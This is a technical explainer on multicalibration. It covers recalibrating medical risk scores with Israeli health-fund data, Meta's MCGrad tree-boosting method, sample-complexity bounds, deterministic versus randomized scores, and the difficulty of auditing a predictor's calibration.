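### Recalibrating medical risk scores

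Doctors often use risk formulas that researchers developed on other populations, so we can't assume the formulas were trained well on local data. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona, Rothblum and colleagues tested an adapted version of the 2018 algorithm on two such formulas, the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which predict cardiovascular disease, and FRAX, which predicts fractures due to osteoporosis. They used records from Clalit, a large Israeli health fund.

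The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. For each group, the researchers calculated a ratio that compares predicted with observed risk and equals 1 when the two agree. After a local adjustment, the ratio for the whole population was 1.01 for PCE and 0.99 for FRAX. An earlier presentation of the study, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), gives the spread across groups. The ranges in the table leave out the highest and lowest fifths of the groups.

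| | PCE | FRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,021,041 | 1,116,324 |
| Age | 40–79 | 50–90 |
| Ratio before recalibration | 0.81–1.49 | 0.87–1.25 |
| Ratio after recalibration | 0.97–1.07 | 0.95–1.03 |
| Reduction in variance across groups | 98.8% | 94.3% |

The formulas didn't get worse at ranking patients by risk. The study shows that the algorithm can correct large errors within groups when there is plenty of data. The outcomes in the study are also less open to dispute than arrests or health costs.

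However, the researchers required at least 5,000 people in each group, and they tested the corrected scores on patients left out of training but only within the same health fund, according to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of such methods. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) points out that medical models often perform worse when used in a different place or time.

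### Naming features instead of groups

Engineers at Meta found that many colleagues struggled to say which groups a model should protect. Their algorithm *MCGrad* needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It applies boosting to small decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions.

The trees also receive the current score as an input, so one branch can isolate people under 30 in Brazil with scores between 0.2 and 0.3 (a category in the 2018 paper's sense) and raise their scores if they are too low. As in the 2018 algorithm, a correction can create new errors elsewhere, so the next round fits new trees to the updated scores. The rounds stop when the log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, no longer falls on held-out data. If the first round doesn't reduce it, the original model stays unchanged. Limiting the procedure to one round more than doubled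 the multicalibration error on six of 11 public datasets.

The engineers compared several methods on these datasets, each starting from a logistic regression. They used Hansen and colleagues' short lists of groups and a much larger set they generated by combining features. They measured error in the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration, and the table shows each method's average reduction in that error. Discretization-free multicalibration is a recent method that also uses boosted trees but needs a list of groups.

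| Method | Listed groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Discretization-free multicalibration | 51% | 11.9% |
| Original 2018 algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

On the listed groups, the 2018 algorithm did more than twice as well as isotonic regression. *MCGrad* says its results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Hansen and colleagues' clearest negative result was for neural networks, which can fit more complicated patterns than logistic regression.

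The second column supports the critics who worry about the choice of groups. The 2018 algorithm corrected the scores for the groups on its list but did almost nothing for the other groups, and on four datasets it increased the error for the worst of those.

Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, the MCGrad version did significantly better on 24. On another platform, engineers compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. It reduced log loss on 88.7% of them, with a median reduction of 1.39%. In a later comparison of 65 models, it reduced log loss on 80.3%, with a median reduction of 0.86%.

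These figures measure predictive performance over all users, so they don't show whether any particular group received fairer scores. Many engineers may want the method for its accuracy alone, and those at Meta would not accept lower accuracy in return for better multicalibration.

Listing features is easier than listing groups, but someone still has to choose the features. If a company doesn't give the algorithm its users' ethnicity, the trees can identify ethnic groups only through other features that correlate with ethnicity. The default settings also prevent any branch of a tree from isolating fewer than 160 people in the training data.

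## What the guarantee costs in data and computation

Multicalibration takes more labelled examples and more computing time than plain calibration. In 2026, a series of papers largely settled how many more examples it takes.

### Why the algorithm can't simply reuse its sample

For multiaccuracy alone, an algorithm has to estimate the average outcome in each group in C. The list of averages is fixed before the data arrive, so standard statistics applies and about log|C|/(α²γ) examples are enough. Because of the logarithm, a million groups need only twice as many examples as a thousand.

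Multicalibration has no such list, because its algorithm checks categories such as the members of S who currently score 0.6, and earlier corrections determine who those people are. If the sample happens to contain too many members of S who repaid their loans, the algorithm raises the scores in S too far, and this error affects which categories it checks next. After many rounds, it may be checking the very categories for which the sample is misleading. The final scores would then look calibrated on the sample but would not be calibrated for other people.

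One remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every correction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* reports that this naive approach needs about log|C|/(α⁶γ⁶) examples. The paper instead runs its guess-and-check oracle with differential privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output. Researchers developed the idea to protect confidential data, but it also guards against overfitting. If no single record has much influence on the answers, the answers reveal little about the sample's quirks, so later questions can't be fitted to those quirks.

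The oracle does this by adding random noise when it compares the algorithm's guess with the sample average. Confirming a good guess reveals almost nothing about the sample, so only corrections reveal much. With λ = α, the method needs about log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) labelled examples.

With α = γ = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the factor log|C|, the naive approach needs 10¹² examples and the private one 10⁷. Privacy accounts for only part of this difference, because the paper also counts the corrections more carefully. With that count, using fresh samples would require 10¹⁰ examples. If all the algorithm's questions were fixed in advance, 10⁵ would be enough. Both bounds require more data for smaller groups, and reducing γ to 0.01 multiplies the private method's requirement by about 32 and the naive one's by a million.

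Even 10⁷ is about ten times the number of patients in either of the Clalit studies, where recalibration worked well. The bound covers the worst possible population, and real populations can require much less data.

### Why the search is hard

Learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning on C (Theorem 4.4 of the 2018 paper).

The proof uses a multicalibrated predictor for weak learning, which means finding any rule that correlates with the labels. Suppose people have labels between −1 and 1 that average zero, but an unknown group S in C, making up 30% of the population, has labels that average 0.4. The learner trains a multicalibrated predictor on these labels, requiring calibration on the whole population and on every group in C, and uses the sign of each person's score as the rule.

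Calibration on S makes the scores there average about 0.4, so the absolute value of the scores averages at least 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 over the whole population. Calibration on the whole population means that people who score v have labels averaging about v, so the product of their labels and the sign of their score averages about |v|. The rule therefore has a correlation of at least 0.12 with the labels, minus an allowance of about 4α for calibration error. If the labels don't average zero or S is smaller than γ, a constant rule is enough.

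Agnostic learning is known to be hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that for some constant t > 0, every general method of learning multicalibrated predictors needs time of order at least |C|^t. Roughly, the assumptions are that some rules are easy to apply but produce results that look random to anyone without a secret key. The most ambitious version of the definition protects every group that a polynomial-size circuit can identify. Since |C| can grow exponentially with the number of recorded features, no efficient algorithm can achieve that version for every population.

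### The number of examples needed

The 2026 papers measure error differently from the original. For the members of a group with score v, they take the gap between v and the average outcome, and multiply it by those members' share of the whole population. They add up the results over all scores, and the multicalibration error ε is the largest total for any group. Like the other measures that average over the whole population, ε gives little weight to errors in small groups, so its exponents are not directly comparable with those of α.

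*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) converts earlier results to the new measure, under which the original algorithm needs about ε⁻⁷ examples and randomized methods from 2022 and 2023 need about ε⁻⁴. It then proves that, up to logarithmic factors, ε⁻³ examples are enough and no method can do better in the worst case. Plain calibration needs only about ε⁻², because a predictor that gives everyone the average outcome is already calibrated. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these figures are 10¹⁴, 10⁸, 10⁶ and 10⁴.

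The method that achieves ε⁻³ goes through the examples one at a time, fixes a rule before it sees each outcome, and averages these rules at the end. If it uses K scores, rounding to them adds an error of about 1/K, and estimating K averages from n examples adds an error of about √(K/n). The two errors are equal when K is n^(1/3), which makes the total error about n^(−1/3).

Collina and colleagues prove that fewer examples can't suffice by constructing a population in which multicalibration amounts to learning the true probabilities. The population contains about 1/ε equally common types of people, whose true probabilities rise from one type to the next like a staircase. A hidden code determines the exact height of each step. For any score v, the types with a true probability below v form the lower part of the staircase.

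The proof needs few groups, at most a power of log(1/ε), because combinations of them can approximate every such lower part. A predictor with a small error on these groups must be close to the true probabilities on average, and anyone who knows the probabilities that well can read the code. But reading it takes many examples. At ε = 0.01 there are about 100 types, and distinguishing between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 takes about 10,000 examples of each type, or about a million in all.

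The bound doesn't apply if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. Any k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells, according to which groups each person belongs to. Predicting the cell's average outcome for everyone in it takes about 2^k/ε² examples. This works well for small k, but 14 overlapping groups can create 16,384 cells, and the method then needs fewer than ε⁻³ examples only when ε is below 1/16,384.

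### Random and fixed scores

The method that Collina and colleagues used draws each person's score at random from several possibilities. Two identical applicants can therefore receive different scores, and an applicant who asks again may get a new one. This makes decisions harder to reproduce and audit, which is awkward for a standard meant to make predictions trustworthy.

Drawing each person's score once and keeping it doesn't always preserve calibration. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an example with two equally common types of people, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. The predictor gives the first type a score of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. These scores are calibrated, since a third of the people who score 1/3 have the outcome and two-thirds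 of those who score 2/3 do. But if the predictor always gives each type the same one of these two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

The problem arises only with types common enough to matter. If every type is rare, the errors from fixing the scores average out. If a type is very common, the algorithm can estimate its true probability directly. Many types fall in between, so Noarov and Roth calculate a confidence interval for each type's true probability and restrict the algorithm to scores near that interval. The more often a type appears in the data, the narrower its interval and the less its score can vary before the algorithm fixes it. The resulting predictor has fixed scores and needs about ε⁻³ + log|C|/ε² examples, so randomness doesn't meaningfully reduce the number of examples needed. Earlier methods with fixed scores needed about ε⁻⁶ or more.

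### When C is too large to list

These algorithms still go through the groups one by one. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) asked what happens if the algorithm can access the class C only through an optimisation routine. The routine takes a list of people with positive or negative weights and returns the rule in C that best separates the positive weights from the negative ones.

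The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of people that its rules can split into members and non-members in every possible way. Rules of the form "older than t" have dimension 1, because a cutoff can include or exclude any one person, but no cutoff can include the younger of two people without the older. The VC dimension replaces log|C| and can be finite even when the class is infinite.

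Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, whereas a method that can list the groups, or a finite set of rules that approximates them, needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to about 100,000 and 11,000 examples. When d is at least about 1/ε, no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of calls to the routine can use substantially fewer examples than Okoroafor's. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ examples.

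The algorithm still needs a lot of computation. The number of calls to the routine that finds the best rule grows as d/ε⁶, which is 100 million in the same example. The hardness theorem also still applies, because that routine is itself an agnostic learner, and a fast one may not exist.

### Checking someone else's predictor

With a short list of groups, an outside auditor can compare scores with outcomes in each group. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, calculated how much data this takes. Suppose an auditor wants to measure calibration error to within 0.05 in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, at every score that at least a tenth of the group receives. Constants aside, the auditor needs 40,000 examples times a logarithm of the number of groups and candidate predictors. The guarantee covers all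 the predictors at once, even one that somebody picked because it looked good on the same data, so a regulator can compare many predictors on a single sample.

A class of groups too large to list creates a computational problem that more data can't solve. A group's scores may be too high at some values and too low at others, and the multicalibration error adds up the sizes of these gaps, ignoring their signs. The optimisation routine can only maximise a sum whose signs are already fixed, so the auditor has to specify in advance which scores are too high and which are too low. With m different scores, there are 2^m combinations to try.

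Okoroafor proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm running in time polynomial in m and d can always estimate the error to within a small constant factor, even for classes where the optimisation routine is very fast. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two sets with as many links as possible between them. Each node becomes a score, and choosing "too high" or "too low" for that score puts the node in one set or the other.

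For a predictor with m scores, fewer than 4m well-chosen patterns give an estimate that is right to within a factor of √m. With 100 scores, that means fewer than 400 patterns and an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten. The learning algorithm uses the same patterns but can tolerate this inaccuracy, because it chooses the scores and can make the error on every pattern small enough to compensate. An auditor cannot compensate this way because it cannot change the scores.

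So a developer who used such an algorithm can have good reason to say that the error is small, while an outsider with only the finished predictor may not be able to confirm it. Auditors can still prove a violation by finding one badly scored group. They can also calculate the swap error, which allows a different worst group at each score and takes only 2m calls to the routine. The swap error is never smaller than the multicalibration error, so if it is low, the multicalibration error is low too. But it can be up to m times larger, so a high value doesn't prove that the multicalibration error is high.

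### Cheaper and costlier targets

In 2021, Cynthia Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Gal Yona interpreted the guarantee as a form of what they called outcome indistinguishability. In their setup, an observer sees a person's features, the person's score and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the toss of a coin weighted by the score. The predictor passes if no test in an agreed collection can distinguish the two cases. Multicalibration is equivalent to one version of this condition, so the scores can differ from the true probabilities as long as these tests can't detect the difference.

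The interpretation also helps explain how many examples multicalibration needs. Noarov and Roth proved that passing a finite collection of tests takes about log(number of tests)/ε² examples. For multicalibration, a test consists of a group and a plus or minus sign for each of about 1/ε scores, so each group gives about 2^(1/ε) tests. The logarithm of that number is about 1/ε, which is the third factor of 1/ε in the number of examples.

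Omniprediction needs far fewer tests. A loss function assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, and users of the same predictor may want different penalties. A bank may care most about defaults, while a housing charity may care most about good applicants who are turned away. An omnipredictor lets each user turn its scores into decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a benchmark class, for any loss function in a broad family. Multicalibration on a suitable collection of groups achieves this, but methods that aim for omniprediction directly need only about ε⁻² examples, multiplied by a measure of how complex the loss functions and benchmark rules are.

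Calibrated multiaccuracy combines multiaccuracy with calibration on the whole population. It is enough for omniprediction and for several uses in complexity theory. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, proved that it needs about ε^(−5/2) examples if scores may be random and, with a modest number of groups, about ε^(−8/3) if they must be fixed. Randomness does help here, because random rounding can leave the average score unchanged (0.37 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 otherwise), and a careful choice of rounding points makes most of the remaining errors cancel.

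The saving weakens protection for the people the 2018 paper was meant to help. A group's qualified members may still get scores that are too low if its other members get scores that are too high and opposite errors outside the group offset both.

Some targets require more examples than ordinary multicalibration. A hospital, for instance, may want to predict the average, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of patients' lengths of stay. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that variance alone can be impossible to multicalibrate. If half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two, the variance is 0 within each half but 1/4 among all patients, so a predictor that correctly gives everyone a variance of 0 is wrong for the whole group. Predicting the average as well solves the problem because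 it separates the two halves. In general, predicting k such quantities together takes about ε^−(k+2) examples.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and assumes a modest number of groups.

| Target | Examples needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Omniprediction, for simple loss functions and benchmark rules | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | ε^(−5/2) | 100,000 |
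| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | ε^(−8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration of average, variance and skewness | ε⁻⁵ | 10 billion |

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues defined low-degree multicalibration, which is stronger than multiaccuracy but weaker than full multicalibration. It multiplies each person's error by a polynomial in the score before averaging over a group. A constant polynomial gives multiaccuracy. A linear one also detects errors that rise or fall with the score, as in the earlier example where everyone has true probability 1/2 but half the group scores 1 and the other half 0. They proved that several of multicalibration's benefits for accuracy and fairness need only low-degree polynomials. The reduction in the number of examples needed is greatest when there are many possible outcomes, because the number needed for full multicalibration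 grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.
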